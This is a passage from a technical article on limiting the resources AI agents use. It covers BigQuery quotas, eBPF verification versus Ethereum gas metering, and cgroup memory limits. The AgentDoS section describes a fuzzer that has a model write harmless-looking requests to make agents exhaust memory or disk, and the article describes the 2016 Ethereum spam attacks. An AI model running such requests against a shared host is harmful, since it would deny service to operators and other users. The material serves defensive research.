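Customers who pay for slots can set such a maximum. With 100 slots, the same join would have needed at least 466 seconds. A 300-second timeout would have stopped it after at most 30,000 slot-seconds, and the customer would have paid about 50 cents without getting an answer.

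### How many queries agents send

Per-query limits don't cap the number of queries an agent sends to complete a task. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) counted these queries in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, a study at the University of California, Berkeley. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required data from two separate databases, such as matching customer records in one with their activity in another. The model attempted each task twice, and about half the attempts were correct.

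| Purpose of the query | Average per attempt | With hints from an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring particular columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Trying part of the answer | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Trying the whole answer | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All SQL queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

The agent used only about one query in ten to try to answer the whole question. It used most of the others to learn what the database contained, which a human analyst might already know. The hints supplied some of that knowledge, for example by naming the column that held a certain fact, and reduced the total by 18%.

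Many of the queries repeated the same work. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt each BIRD question 50 times independently. They broke the resulting query plans into their component steps, such as scanning a table and filtering it, and found that often fewer than 10 to 20% of the steps were different. A database that detected the repetition could do each step once and share the result. The saving is hard to judge from these figures because they count steps without measuring how much work each one takes. BigQuery does not charge when it can return a result from its cache, but the cache helps only when the agent repeats an entire query. Two different queries that scan the same table are both charged in full.

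Extra queries improve the answers, so operators can't simply forbid them. As the number of requests increased in the BIRD experiment, success rates rose by 14 to 70%, depending on the model and on whether the attempts ran in parallel or in sequence. Eizaguirre and colleagues stopped their agent after its first full query to avoid runaway bills, which left it no chance to correct a mistake.

The load also depends heavily on how developers build the agent. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) compared four systems on 50 questions. APEX-SQL ran a median of 18 database queries per question and FlexSQL ran 20, while ReFoRCE and the paper's own system each ran four. FlexSQL drafts four candidate plans and explores the tables separately for each one, while the paper's system chooses the relevant tables once at the start. The paper's system was also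 about three times as accurate as ReFoRCE with the same number of queries, so a low count does not have to mean poor answers.

Liu and colleagues propose that databases send the agent cost estimates before running a query, so that the agent can narrow it, perhaps from the whole United States to California. They tested hints about the data but not cost feedback, which would also depend on the agent acting on it.

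If an operator caps each BigQuery query at 10 gibibytes, an agent that sends 20 queries can still spend up to 1.22 dollars on a task, and 50 such agents working in parallel can spend up to 61 dollars. Google Cloud also lets customers limit the data that a user or a whole project processes per day, and it blocks further queries once the quota runs out, whether or not the agent cooperates. An agent that uses up a project-wide quota may block human analysts' queries, so it is safer to give the agent a separate account with its own quota.

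## Linux eBPF and Ethereum: proving a limit in advance and metering during execution

BigQuery can work out the price of most queries in advance. But agents also write programs in general-purpose languages such as Python. These programs can repeat a step any number of times, and no method can always tell from a program's text whether it will finish. Two widely used systems deal with this problem in different ways. Linux accepts certain small programs only after checking the paths through them. The Ethereum blockchain lets programs loop freely, but charges for every instruction and stops a program when its prepaid budget runs out.

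### What no checker can do

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose somebody had written a checker that could. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own text, loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will loop forever. The checker is wrong about this program whatever it answers, so no checker can always be right.

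Henry Rice published a more general result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if a question about what a program computes has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no checker can answer it correctly for all programs. One such question is whether a program ever outputs a negative number. The theorem doesn't cover running time, because two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds, but similar arguments apply. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program's running time grows no faster than the square of its input's length.

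These proofs rule out a checker that handles every program and is always right, but more limited checkers are possible. A designer can restrict the language, for instance by requiring every loop to state its number of repetitions and forbidding functions that call themselves. Every program in such a language stops, and a checker can multiply the repetitions to get an upper bound, much as a GraphQL validator multiplies list limits. A designer can also have the checker approve only programs it can prove will stop, which means it rejects some harmless programs that are too complicated for it to analyze.

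The question can also be answered if it includes a limit on the number of steps. A computer can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for up to a million steps. This is useless as an advance check because it takes as long as running the program, but metering with a hard limit works this way.

Engineers have long calculated upper bounds on running time for machines in which a late answer is dangerous, such as a car's airbag controller, which has only milliseconds to decide. In worst-case execution-time analysis, a tool looks for the slowest path through a program and adds up the longest time each instruction could take on a particular processor. Programmers help by avoiding constructs that are hard to predict, and they often have to declare how many times each loop can repeat. The bound holds only for that processor. It may also be far too high, because the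 tool has to assume the slow case whenever it cannot rule it out, and reading a value from main memory can take a hundred times longer than reading it from the processor's cache.

### How Linux checks a program before running it

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory, processors and devices that all other programs use. It can stop an ordinary program that gets stuck in a loop, but a mistake inside the kernel itself can freeze or crash the whole machine. Linux nevertheless lets administrators add small programs to a running kernel through eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. Each program must first pass a verifier, which analyses whether it is safe to run (*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, 2024).

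The Linux kernel documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes how the verifier checks a program in two steps. It first maps how the program can move from one instruction to another, and rejects the program if any instructions are unreachable. It then follows every possible path from the first instruction, simulating each instruction and recording what the program's working storage could contain. That storage includes a 512-byte stack. The verifier rejects the program if any path could lead to a forbidden memory access, even if the program would never take that path in practice.

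The number of paths can grow quickly: a program that makes 20 independent yes-or-no choices in a row has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. The verifier saves time by abandoning a path when it reaches a situation that an earlier path has already shown to be safe. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *bpf* Q&A, the verifier explores at most one million instructions per program and also limits branches and nested function calls. Programs from users without special privileges can contain at most 4,096 instructions. The Linux verifier rejects any program it can't finish checking, unlike Cloudflare, which let traffic through unchecked during its 2019 outage.

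Early versions of the verifier rejected every loop. Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* describes one that looked for loops in its first step and gave up after following 64,000 instructions. To repeat something ten times, programmers had the compiler write out ten copies, which made programs longer and was not always possible. Since version 5.3 of the kernel, released in 2019, the verifier has accepted loops that it can follow to the end. eBPF Docs notes that every repetition counts towards the limit, so a loop that runs 100 times and contains 20 instructions and a few branches uses a few thousand of the million instructions allowed. This does not contradict Turing's proof, because the verifier may still reject a loop that would finish, such as one that stops after two million instructions.

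The instruction limit is meant to ensure that programs finish in a reasonable time, as *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* explains. A processor that executes a billion simple instructions a second runs a million of them in a millisecond. But this assumes that every instruction is simple, and some call much larger pieces of code.

### Helper functions

An eBPF program can call helper functions, which are ordinary kernel code that does work the program could not do itself. The verifier checks the call but does not analyse the code inside the helper. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* that this undermines the verifier's guarantees. For each of the 249 helpers in one version of Linux, they traced which other kernel functions it could call, directly or indirectly. Some could call none, but 34.5% could call at least 500.

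To test the guarantee that programs terminate, the researchers wrote a program that the verifier accepted but whose running time they could extend through helper calls. They ran it for 800 seconds, long enough to hold up other work in the kernel, and calculated that a larger version would run for millions of years. Even that version would eventually stop, so the verifier was strictly correct that the program was finite. But the instruction count was a poor guide to running time, as a count of GraphQL resolver calls can be.

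Linux developers have been reluctant to let unprivileged users load such programs, partly because they don't fully trust the verifier, so the main risks are administrators' mistakes and attackers who have already gained special privileges. Jia and colleagues found 40 security-related bugs that Linux developers had fixed in the verifier (22) and helpers (18) in 2021 and 2022. Only two were deadlocks or hangs, and most of the others involved memory errors.

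They argue more broadly that strict checking encourages people to work around it. The verifier often rejects correct programs, so programmers have to rewrite them or split them into pieces. Developers have responded partly by adding more helpers, about 50 every two years, which moves work into code that the verifier does not examine. A stricter verifier could therefore make the kernel less safe if it increases the demand for helpers.

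Programs that pass verification individually can also cause problems when combined. Chintamaneni, Somaraju and Williams, in *Unsafe kernel extension composition via BPF program nesting*, point out that the verifier checks each program separately. Through helper functions, one program can trigger another before the first has finished. Each may stay within its own stack limit, but the kernel has to hold all of their stacks at once.

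Jia and colleagues propose relying less on proofs made before a program runs. Programmers would write kernel programs in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors, and a watchdog timer would stop any program that ran too long. Stopping a program safely is the difficult part, because it may still hold a lock, which gives it exclusive use of a resource, and other parts of the kernel could wait for that lock forever. They therefore want the kernel to record each resource a program acquires, along with trusted code for releasing it, and to run that code whenever it stops a program early.

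Other researchers have combined the two approaches. KFlex, presented in slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, still uses the verifier for a program's interactions with the kernel but checks much of the rest while the program runs. According to the slides, KFlex tries to avoid having to choose between severely restricting programs so they run at full speed and allowing almost any program but spending time on checks throughout. An earlier research system, VINO, chose the second option and could forcibly stop programs that hung.

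### How Ethereum charges for each instruction

Ethereum is a public record that thousands of computers, called nodes, maintain together. Users can store programs, known as smart contracts, in it and start them by sending a transaction. Nodes traditionally run every transaction to check the result, so an endless loop could block the whole network. Ethereum's designers wanted to allow loops of any kind, so they chose to meter programs during execution instead of using a verifier to prove a limit in advance.

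The meter counts in units called gas. *Broken Metre*, a paper Perez and Livshits presented in 2020, describes how it worked at the time. Each instruction used a set amount of gas, such as 3 for an addition, 5 for a multiplication and 20,000 for storing a number in an empty location. Every transaction also used a base amount of 21,000. The sender chose a gas limit and offered a price per unit in ether, Ethereum's currency. Ethereum reserves enough ether to cover the whole limit before execution and returns the unused part if the transaction succeeds.

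Their example is a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the answer, which costs 41,014 gas with the base charge. Suppose the program then tries to store a second number in another empty location, and the sender has set a limit of 50,000:

| Step | Gas needed | Gas left |
|---|---|---|
| Base charge | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| Load 2 and 3 | 6 | 28,994 |
| Multiply them | 5 | 28,989 |
| Load the first storage location | 3 | 28,986 |
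| Store 6 there | 20,000 | 8,986 |
| Load the second number and its location | 6 | 8,980 |
| Store the second number | 20,000 | not enough |

The node stops before the second store and undoes the first, leaving both locations empty. The sender still pays for all 50,000 units, which would have been about 7 cents at the typical prices of early 2020. With a limit of 61,020, the program would have finished.

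Undoing the first store prevents the program from leaving its data half changed. A contract that moves money between two accounts, for instance, must not subtract it from one and then stop before adding it to the other. The node can undo the changes because it holds all the data the contract can change and keeps the old values until the transaction ends. But it cannot recover the processor time it has used, so Ethereum charges for failed transactions too.

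A gas limit can also make a working contract fail later. Perez and Livshits describe MadMax, a tool that looks for contracts with a loop over all their users. Such a contract may work for the first hundred users, but beyond a certain number it always runs out of gas, and the money it holds may then be stuck.

Gas limits a program's running time only if operations are priced correctly. If one unit of gas never represents more than *t* seconds of work, a program with a limit of *G* units cannot run longer than *G* × *t* seconds. Ethereum's designers aimed for one unit per microsecond. In early 2020, a block, the batch of transactions that nodes process together, could contain 10 million gas, which would have taken ten seconds at that rate. Most transactions were much faster, with an average of about 20 million gas a second on the researchers' test machine, but the slower exceptions were dangerous.

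### The underpriced instructions of 2016

In September 2016, attackers flooded Ethereum with valid, fully paid transactions that repeatedly used an instruction for looking up another contract. The instruction cost only 20 gas, although it could make a node read from its disk. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016) reported that a block could require about 50,000 disk reads and take 20 to 60 seconds to check. Nodes produced blocks two to three times more slowly than usual, though the network never stopped completely.

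Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, asked users to give their nodes more memory for recently used data. He also asked miners, who assembled the blocks at the time, to cut the gas limit per block to about a third of its previous level. The lower limit reduced the longest possible delay by a similar factor, but it also left less room for legitimate transactions, because a limit on total gas applies to all instructions, not just the underpriced one.

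A second attack soon followed, using an instruction that required no gas and could create new accounts. The attackers created so many accounts that nodes began to run short of memory. In *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, Swende (2016) asked miners to lower the block limit further, to 500,000 gas, and announced two changes to the network's rules. The first would raise the gas charge for the lookup from 20 to 700 and for the free instruction from zero to 5,000, with an extra charge when it created an account. The second would remove the empty accounts the attackers had left. Ethereum's automatic undo could not remove them because it applies only to transactions that fail, and these had succeeded.

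### Why fixed prices go wrong

Perez and Livshits examined whether the new prices matched the actual work. They replayed about two and a half months of transactions from 2018 on a machine of the kind that people commonly used as a node. Even simple arithmetic was inconsistent:

| Instruction | Price in gas | Average time in nanoseconds | Gas per microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 82 | 36.5 |
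| Multiplication | 5 | 97 | 51.6 |
| Division | 5 | 476 | 10.5 |
| Raising to a power | about 51 | 288 | 177.1 |

For the same amount of gas, division took about 17 times as long as raising a number to a power. Setting the right gas amount was harder still for instructions that might read from the disk, because their speed depended on whether the machine already had the data in memory. In one test with large contracts, execution was 24 to 33 times faster when the data was in memory. A single fixed gas amount for such an instruction will be too high in one case or too low in the other.

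The researchers also compared the gas each transaction used with its running time and the storage it allocated. After the 2016 price changes, gas had a correlation of 0.91 with storage and 0.51 with running time. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in running time, so the researchers overstate the problem when they describe running time as seeming "completely uncorrelated" with gas. Still, an operator could not use gas to predict how long an unusual program would take.

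They then constructed valid contracts that ran as slowly as possible for the gas they used. The slowest full block took about 93 seconds, compared with around half a second for ordinary contracts using the same amount of gas. Geth, the most popular node software, needed 76 seconds for a similar load, and its main rival, Parity, needed 47, or 18 on a faster machine. New blocks arrived about every 13 seconds, so the affected nodes would have fallen behind. The researchers estimated that an attacker could cause this for less than a dollar per block. They tested it only on a private network, and nobody knew how many real nodes ran on similar hardware, so it is unclear how much of the Ethereum network would have been affected.

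Ethereum's developers took the report seriously and spent more than a year on the protocol changes. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) explains why their first proposal failed. They wanted to charge a penalty whenever a program looked up something that did not exist. However, a node learns that the item is missing only after doing the lookup, and by then the program may not have enough gas left to pay the penalty. An attacker could have repeated such partly unpaid lookups within a single transaction. A meter therefore has to charge for work before it is done, so the price must cover the case that takes the most work.

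The solution they adopted in April 2021 makes the first access to an item expensive and later accesses in the same transaction cheap. This matches how the machine behaves, because after the first access the data is usually in memory. The total gas that ordinary users paid rose by less than 1%. Geth's developers had also added a second copy of Ethereum's data in a simpler layout, which uses an extra 25 gigabytes of disk space but makes lookups much faster. Swende and Szilagyi measured both changes with 25 million gas of hostile transactions:

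| | Old data layout | New data layout |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 14.3 s | 1.5 s |
| New prices | 3.1 s | 0.3 s |

The better layout cut the time about tenfold, and the new prices cut it about fivefold. Neither improvement is permanent, since lookups tend to slow down as stored data grows. The developers expected the worst-case time to keep rising for nodes still using the old layout.

### Ethereum's current limits

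Until late 2025, one transaction could use a whole block's gas, by then about 45 million. An upgrade that December capped each transaction at 2²⁴ gas, or about 16.8 million. Wahrstätter (2025) explains in *Fusaka Update* that the cap reduces the risk of denial-of-service attacks, and that smaller transactions will make it easier for nodes to process several at once. The cap does not reduce the total gas in a block, so an attacker with enough money can still fill one with several transactions.

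Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (2025) examined about 252 million transactions over six months and found that the cap would have affected 96,564 of them, or 0.04%. About a fifth of those had set a much higher limit than they needed. The rest would have had to do less work or split it into several transactions. When work is split, Ethereum does not undo the earlier transactions if a later one fails.

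Ethereum's developers are preparing to change the prices of reading and creating stored data, which they last adjusted in 2021. Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) explains that the new prices should match the actual work more closely and allow the network to process about three times as much. New data stays on the nodes' disks, and the upgrade will meter its creation separately from other work. According to the Ethereum Improvement Proposal for this change, the database for such data had reached about 390 gibibytes on a Geth node by January 2026.

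Correcting a price can break contracts that depend on the old one. Some contracts pass a fixed amount of gas to another contract, and that amount may no longer be enough after the change. The Ethereum Foundation replayed past transactions at the new prices, and the large majority had the same result. Many of the others needed only a higher gas limit, but some failed even with much more gas. A contract's code is generally permanent, so its owner can't always repair it.

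Concern about such contracts led the Ethereum Foundation (2026) to postpone a test of the upgrade in October. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* that security reviews found about 200 issues, none critical, and that the developers decided to keep the new prices unchanged. The test is now due on December 15, 2026, and the main network upgrade has no date yet.

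### What a proof requires and what a meter requires

| | eBPF verifier | Ethereum gas |
|---|---|---|
| Programs it accepts | Those it can check within its limits | Any program, including endless loops |
| When an excessive program fails | Before it starts | Partway through |
| What has to be correct | The verifier and its assumptions about helpers | The price of every instruction |
| Work lost when a program fails | Only the check | Everything up to the stop |
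| Cleaning up | Nothing to undo | The node restores the old data |

Proving a limit in advance works best for small programs that run very often, like those that inspect each network packet, because the kernel checks such a program once and can then run it millions of times without counting instructions. This method would suit few of the programs that agents write. A typical Python script loops over a file of unknown length and calls large libraries, so a verifier as strict as the one in Linux would reject it. A host could offer the agent a smaller language with fixed limits on loops, but the agent could then do less.

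Metering suits ordinary scripts better than proving a limit in advance because the host doesn't have to analyze the program. An operating system can directly measure the processor time and memory a script uses, so it doesn't need to assign a gas value to each instruction as Ethereum does. But if the host only counts tool calls, the count understates the work done by a call that scans a huge table, as Ethereum's gas prices understated the work of disk lookups in 2016.

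The two methods can also work together. Perez and Livshits describe Gastap, a tool that calculates an upper bound on the gas a contract will use. It succeeded for almost all the real contracts in its evaluation. If the sender's gas limit is above that bound, the contract cannot run out of gas before it finishes. The bound is in gas, not seconds, so it stays valid even when the prices are a poor guide to running time. When no bound is available, the meter still stops the program at the gas limit.

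Few agents can undo their actions as thoroughly as Ethereum can. PostgreSQL can cancel a statement and restore the data it changed, but stopping a shell command halfway may leave only some files changed, and the host can restore them only if it saved a copy first. It can't recall a sent email, and stopping a script does not remove a server that the script has already rented. A host can avoid part of this problem by delaying outside effects. For example, it could queue the 500 emails a script writes and send them only after the script has finished within its limits.

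## Open-source agents that run out of memory and disk

Agents often leave files and other data behind even when nothing goes wrong, because developers can't predict what a later step will need. Luo, Dai and colleagues examined how 20 popular open-source agents store data, and made 16 of them stop responding by filling their available memory or disk space (*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, USENIX Security 2026).

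### How long agents keep data

Luo and colleagues sorted the data by when the agent releases it:

- Short-lived data lasts for one turn, meaning one user message and everything the agent does in response. A web page that the agent loads into memory to summarise is an example.
- Long-lived data, such as the record of a conversation, lasts until the chat session ends.
- Full-lifecycle data stays until somebody removes it by hand. Downloaded files often belong here.

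Short-lived data can exhaust a resource only if a single turn uses all of it. Data that lasts for a session can build up over many turns, and data that nobody deletes can build up for months.

A static analysis, which examines code without running it, found 2,025 places in the 20 agents where a user might influence how much data the agent stores and the code had no apparent size limit. For the five best-known agents, the researchers also worked out why 148 of these places kept data after a turn. Of the places that kept data for the session, 27% held the conversation, 36% held activity records for the developers, and 37% held settings such as the list of tools. Of the places that kept data permanently, 38% belonged to tools that download files, and 62% held logs and similar records for developers. Deleting these logs and records sooner would probably not have affected the agents' later work.

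### The test and its results

The researchers built AgentDoS, a fuzzer, which is a program that tests software by sending it many varied inputs. For each suspect place in the code, AgentDoS had a language model write a plain-English request that should lead the agent to run that code. It sent the request, measured how close the agent came to the code and how much memory or disk space it used, and revised the most promising requests. It stayed in one session when testing data that lasts for a session, and otherwise opened a new one each time. It spent up to 20 minutes on each place and recorded a vulnerability if the agent stopped responding. Testing one agent took about six hours and cost about $44 in model use. The researchers share the tool only with people they have vetted.

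AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities:

| When the agent releases the data | Suspect places | Memory vulnerabilities | Disk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one turn | 1,566 | 11 | 6 |
| After the session | 286 | 5 | 0 |
| Never | 173 | 0 | 14 |

Data that the agents never released accounted for 9% of the suspect places but 39% of the vulnerabilities. By publication, 15 of the 36 vulnerabilities had CVE identifiers, which label entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. All 15 were in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI.

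For comparison, the researchers gave the same list of places to AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that several of them helped build. It found three of the vulnerabilities. Its requests usually reached the right code but didn't make the agent use enough memory or disk space. It also opened a new session for every request, so it could not detect data building up within a session. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AgentFuzz is meant to find a different kind of flaw, such as one that lets an outsider's input run code.

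AgentDoS probably missed more vulnerabilities than the paper suggests. Luo and colleagues inspected 103 of the places it had not flagged and found two vulnerabilities, so they report that it found 36 of 38, or 94.7%. But the 103 places were only about 5% of the total. If the rest contained vulnerabilities at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 39 and found only about half of them all. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true number of vulnerabilities is probably well above 38.

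The test conditions made failure more likely because each agent had only the minimum hardware its developers specified or, if they specified none, 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk. A larger server might survive a single turn that uses a lot of memory or disk, but it would still fill up eventually if nobody deleted the files. The agents also ran with their default settings, so the results don't apply to operators who have added their own quotas. All the agents used GPT-4.1, and a newer model might refuse some requests or carry them out differently. The study also assumes that strangers can send the agent requests over the web. A privately run agent is less exposed to strangers but can still fill the disk by accident.

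### A limit on each download but not on the total

One of the vulnerable agents downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. It limited each download to 30 seconds and each session to a maximum number of turns. Luo and colleagues estimate that the timeout capped a file at about 300 megabytes, which implies a connection of 10 megabytes a second. On a connection ten times faster, the same timeout would allow 3 gigabytes.

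The files stayed on the disk after the session ended, and a user could open a new session at any time. On a 10-gigabyte disk:

10,000 MB ÷ 300 MB ≈ 33.3

The 34th download therefore fills the disk, after about 17 minutes if each one takes the full 30 seconds. The disk would actually fill sooner, because the agent's own software takes up some of the space. A one-terabyte disk would fill on the 3,334th download, after about 28 hours.

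Every download in this example is within its limit, but nothing limited the number of downloads, because the cap on turns started again with each session. For disk space, the total also depends on how long the agent keeps each file:

maximum data on disk = files per hour × maximum file size × hours kept

An agent that may download 20 files an hour, each up to 300 megabytes, can fill up to 144 gigabytes of disk if it deletes each file after a day, or 6 gigabytes if it deletes each file after an hour. If it never deletes them, the total has no limit.

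Data can also build up within a single run. AutoGPT lets users assemble agents from ready-made components. NVD's *CVE-2025-32422* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a component that could pass each item in a list to another component for download. Each download had a time limit, but there was no limit on the number of repetitions or the total disk space used. NVD's *CVE-2025-32437* describes a component that measured the length of videos and kept every video until the whole run had finished. If it had deleted each video after measuring it, a run that processed videos one at a time would have needed space for only one. AutoGPT's developers fixed both flaws in version 0.6.63.

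Some agents have a cumulative limit by accident. If the host sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, the conversation eventually exceeds the model's maximum input length and the session cannot continue. Luo and colleagues found that this limit protected one of the places they inspected by hand. Another agent stored every tool result in memory but by default sent none of this history to the model, so the history could keep growing until memory ran out.

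### Requests that look ordinary

Some developers instruct the model to check code for malicious intent before running it. This may catch an attempt to delete a database, but a request to download a file and summarise it looks harmless, and usually is. Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to exhaust resources therefore doesn't need to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. When they switched off the step that revises requests in one experiment, the first drafts still triggered 16 of the 38 known vulnerabilities.

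The harm may also appear during another user's request. If one user has nearly filled the disk, the next user's small download fails, and the server's log makes that second user appear responsible. To find the cause, an operator needs a record of how much each user has stored over time.

The researchers discussed limits with developers and found that balancing security and availability was a major difficulty. An agent writing a literature review may need to download dozens of papers, and a tight limit could stop it before it has them all. Agents also decide while running which earlier results to use, so developers tend to keep everything. These are reasonable objections to tight limits on research files, but they don't justify keeping logs on disk forever.

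The right limit also depends on the task. Forty papers of 5 megabytes each take up 200 megabytes, so a limit of 1 gigabyte would leave plenty of room. The same limit would stop an agent that has to compare a dozen long videos.

### Maximum values for tool arguments

Many MCP tools used by agents take arguments that a validator could cap, such as the number of results. In *AEGIS*, Priya, Taylor and Araujo (2026) reviewed 937 tools on 56 MCP servers for IBM Research and judged that 441 (47%) had at least one argument that could cause excessive resource use. They also cite a scan of 1,000 servers by the security company Enkrypt AI, which found that 15% were vulnerable to resource exhaustion, in some cases because results had no page limit. A related IBM case study, *Preventing multimodal cross domain resource abuse in MCP tools*, describes a dating tool with an enormous search radius and a request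 for extremely long videos.

Writing a rule for every tool would take a long time, partly because servers use different names for the same argument, such as `limit` and `maxResults` for the number of results. AEGIS uses a language model to read each tool's definition, pick out the risky arguments and translate them into a common vocabulary. An administrator can then write one rule, such as a maximum number of images, and apply it to many tools. A gateway between the agents and the servers rejects any call that exceeds the maximum.

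The model, Claude 4 Sonnet, recognised 86% of the 441 tools with risky arguments and missed about 63. It translated the argument names correctly for 83% of the tools. The gateway also lets calls through unchecked if AEGIS has not yet analysed the tool.

AEGIS chooses a maximum by testing the server with larger and larger values until too many calls fail. Priya and colleagues tried this on a server they had built to return small pictures. With 10 pictures per call, fewer than 0.1% of calls failed at every load up to 1,000 simultaneous users. With 100 pictures, errors rose sharply, so AEGIS set the maximum at 10. This protects the server at its busiest, but a lone user who wants 50 pictures from an idle server has to make five calls.

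In the final test, 200 users each asked for 1,000 pictures. Only four requests succeeded without AEGIS, while the paper counts all 200 as successful with it. The paper does not say whether those 200 requests produced pictures, and they may well have been quickly refused, since the gateway rejects calls above the maximum. The result shows that refusing oversized calls can keep a server responsive, but not that the users got any pictures. The processor figures also contain an obvious error, an average higher than the maximum.

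A maximum on each call has the same weakness as the download timeout. An agent can still get 1,000 pictures in 100 calls of 10, and Priya and colleagues explicitly exclude large numbers of requests from their study. Argument limits also do little when the argument is a web address, because a short address can lead to a very large file. The download tool has to count the bytes as they arrive and stop at the limit.

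### Cleanup rules and cumulative budgets

After Luo and colleagues reported the download problem in AutoGPT, its developers introduced three rules. A download can be at most 100 megabytes, the working folder of one run can hold at most 1 gigabyte, and AutoGPT deletes the folder when the task ends. These rules limit the disk space each run uses, but not the total across all runs on a server. Ten simultaneous runs could still fill a 10-gigabyte disk, so the operator also has to limit the number of runs or set a quota for all of them together.

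A cleanup rule works only if it covers every file. SuperAGI deleted the files in its working folder after each session, but an unusual file name could make it save a download outside that folder, where it would not be deleted. This was one of the two vulnerabilities that AgentDoS missed. Another flaw in AutoGPT, NVD's *CVE-2026-33232*, was in the web code around the agent. The server created a temporary file for every request to download an agent, never deleted it, and did not require a login. A validator that checks only the agent's actions would not have covered these requests.

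Quotas can apply to a session, a user or a whole machine. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends quotas per session and per user, a running total of what each session's calls cost, and strict timeouts. A session quota would not have protected the disk in the download example, because a user could open another session. A user quota would work better if people can't easily create new accounts. Only a machine-wide quota limits total use regardless of the number of users, but like BigQuery's project-wide quota, it lets one heavy user block the others.

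Something outside the agent's model should enforce the budget, since a misleading request could lead the model to continue. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the host allocate a budget before execution and independently check whether the task is advancing, while the agent still plans its own steps. If the work is interrupted, the host stops ordinary resource use and allows recovery only from a separate, limited reserve. Without this limit, repeated recovery attempts could use more resources than the original task.

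### Operating-system limits

An operating system can limit the resources an action uses, whatever the action is for. Linux places processes in control groups, or cgroups, and limits each group's processor time and memory. If a group exceeds its hard memory limit and Linux cannot free enough memory, Linux kills a process in the group. These limits do not cap disk use, so the operator needs a separate disk quota.

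Such limits mainly protect other programs on the machine. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested already ran in containers, isolated environments with a fixed share of the hardware, and still stopped responding when they used up their share. If one agent process serves many users, killing it interrupts all of them. Putting each user or tool call in a separate group confines the damage better.

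To set a memory limit, an operator has to know how much memory agents normally need. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this on 144 runs of software engineering tasks. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Haiku 4.5 for 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash for 111. They set no resource limits and recorded memory and processor use every second.

| Measurement | Result |
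|---|---|
| Memory early in a run | about 185 MB |
| Memory during demanding tool calls | usually 500 MB to 2 GB |
| Peak memory, by task | 197 MB to about 4 GB |
| Most extreme task | peak of 4,060 MB, average of 264 MB |
| Average processor use, Haiku | 13.2% of one core |
| Average processor use, GLM | 7.6% of one core |

In the most extreme task, peak memory use was 15.4 times the average, and the bursts generally lasted one or two seconds. Reserving 4 gigabytes for each agent would let a machine with 128 gigabytes hold 32 agents, but most of the memory would be idle most of the time. With a limit of 264 megabytes each, nearly 500 agents would fit, but Linux would kill the agent running this task at its first burst.

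Killing an agent can waste a lot of work. In this setup the conversation was in the agent's memory, so killing the process erased it. Restarting the container and the agent is also slow, since startup took 31 to 48% of the total task time. A second attempt may also go differently. In three runs of one task, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

Memory use depended on what a command did, which a list of allowed tools does not capture. Git commands and tests both run through the same shell tool, but Git commands added 13.5 megabytes on average, while the heaviest 5% of test runs with Haiku added at least 518 megabytes. The number of conversation rounds was almost unrelated to peak memory, so capping rounds would have been a poor substitute for a memory limit.

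Memory could also build up without an attacker. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. Some of these repetitions left up to 502 megabytes of memory occupied, so a limit that was high enough for the first attempt could be too low for later attempts. The study covers only one agent program and one set of tasks, so other agents may need different limits.

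Zheng and colleagues built a prototype, also called AgentCgroup, that gives each shell command its own group inside the agent's. When memory runs short, it slows or freezes less important commands instead of killing them immediately. If it has to kill one, it sends the model a message that gives the command's memory use and suggests a smaller attempt. The researchers replayed recorded memory use from three agent runs that together needed 1,233 megabytes on a system limited to 1,100. Ordinary Linux killed one of the three, while AgentCgroup let all three finish and delayed the most important one by 2.8%. They have not yet tested the prototype with live agents, so nobody knows how well models would respond to its messages.

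Slowing a command stops it from taking more memory quickly, but does not free the memory it already holds. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent that reached 469 megabytes during a command and still held about 150 while it waited for the model. Their system shuts down the environments of waiting agents when memory is short and rebuilds them later. It shuts an environment down only after saving everything the agent needs to continue, so an environment with a background program still running, for example, stays in memory.

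Delays can also change an agent's results. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that measure how fast a program runs and use the result to improve it. If the host slows the program during the measurement, the agent may conclude that its last change was a mistake. TideSand therefore makes a tool call wait until enough processors and memory are free, then runs it at full speed. The wait looks to the agent like a slow response from the model. The system completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as one that reserved the full amount for every agent.

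TideSand predicts a call's needs from the agent's recent calls, and some predictions are too low. When that causes a shortage, TideSand can stop some agents, restore a copy saved before the call and run the call again later. This works for a calculation or a test inside the container, but repeating a call that sends an email or rents a server may send a second email or rent a second server.

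## Tool results that are billed again on every model call

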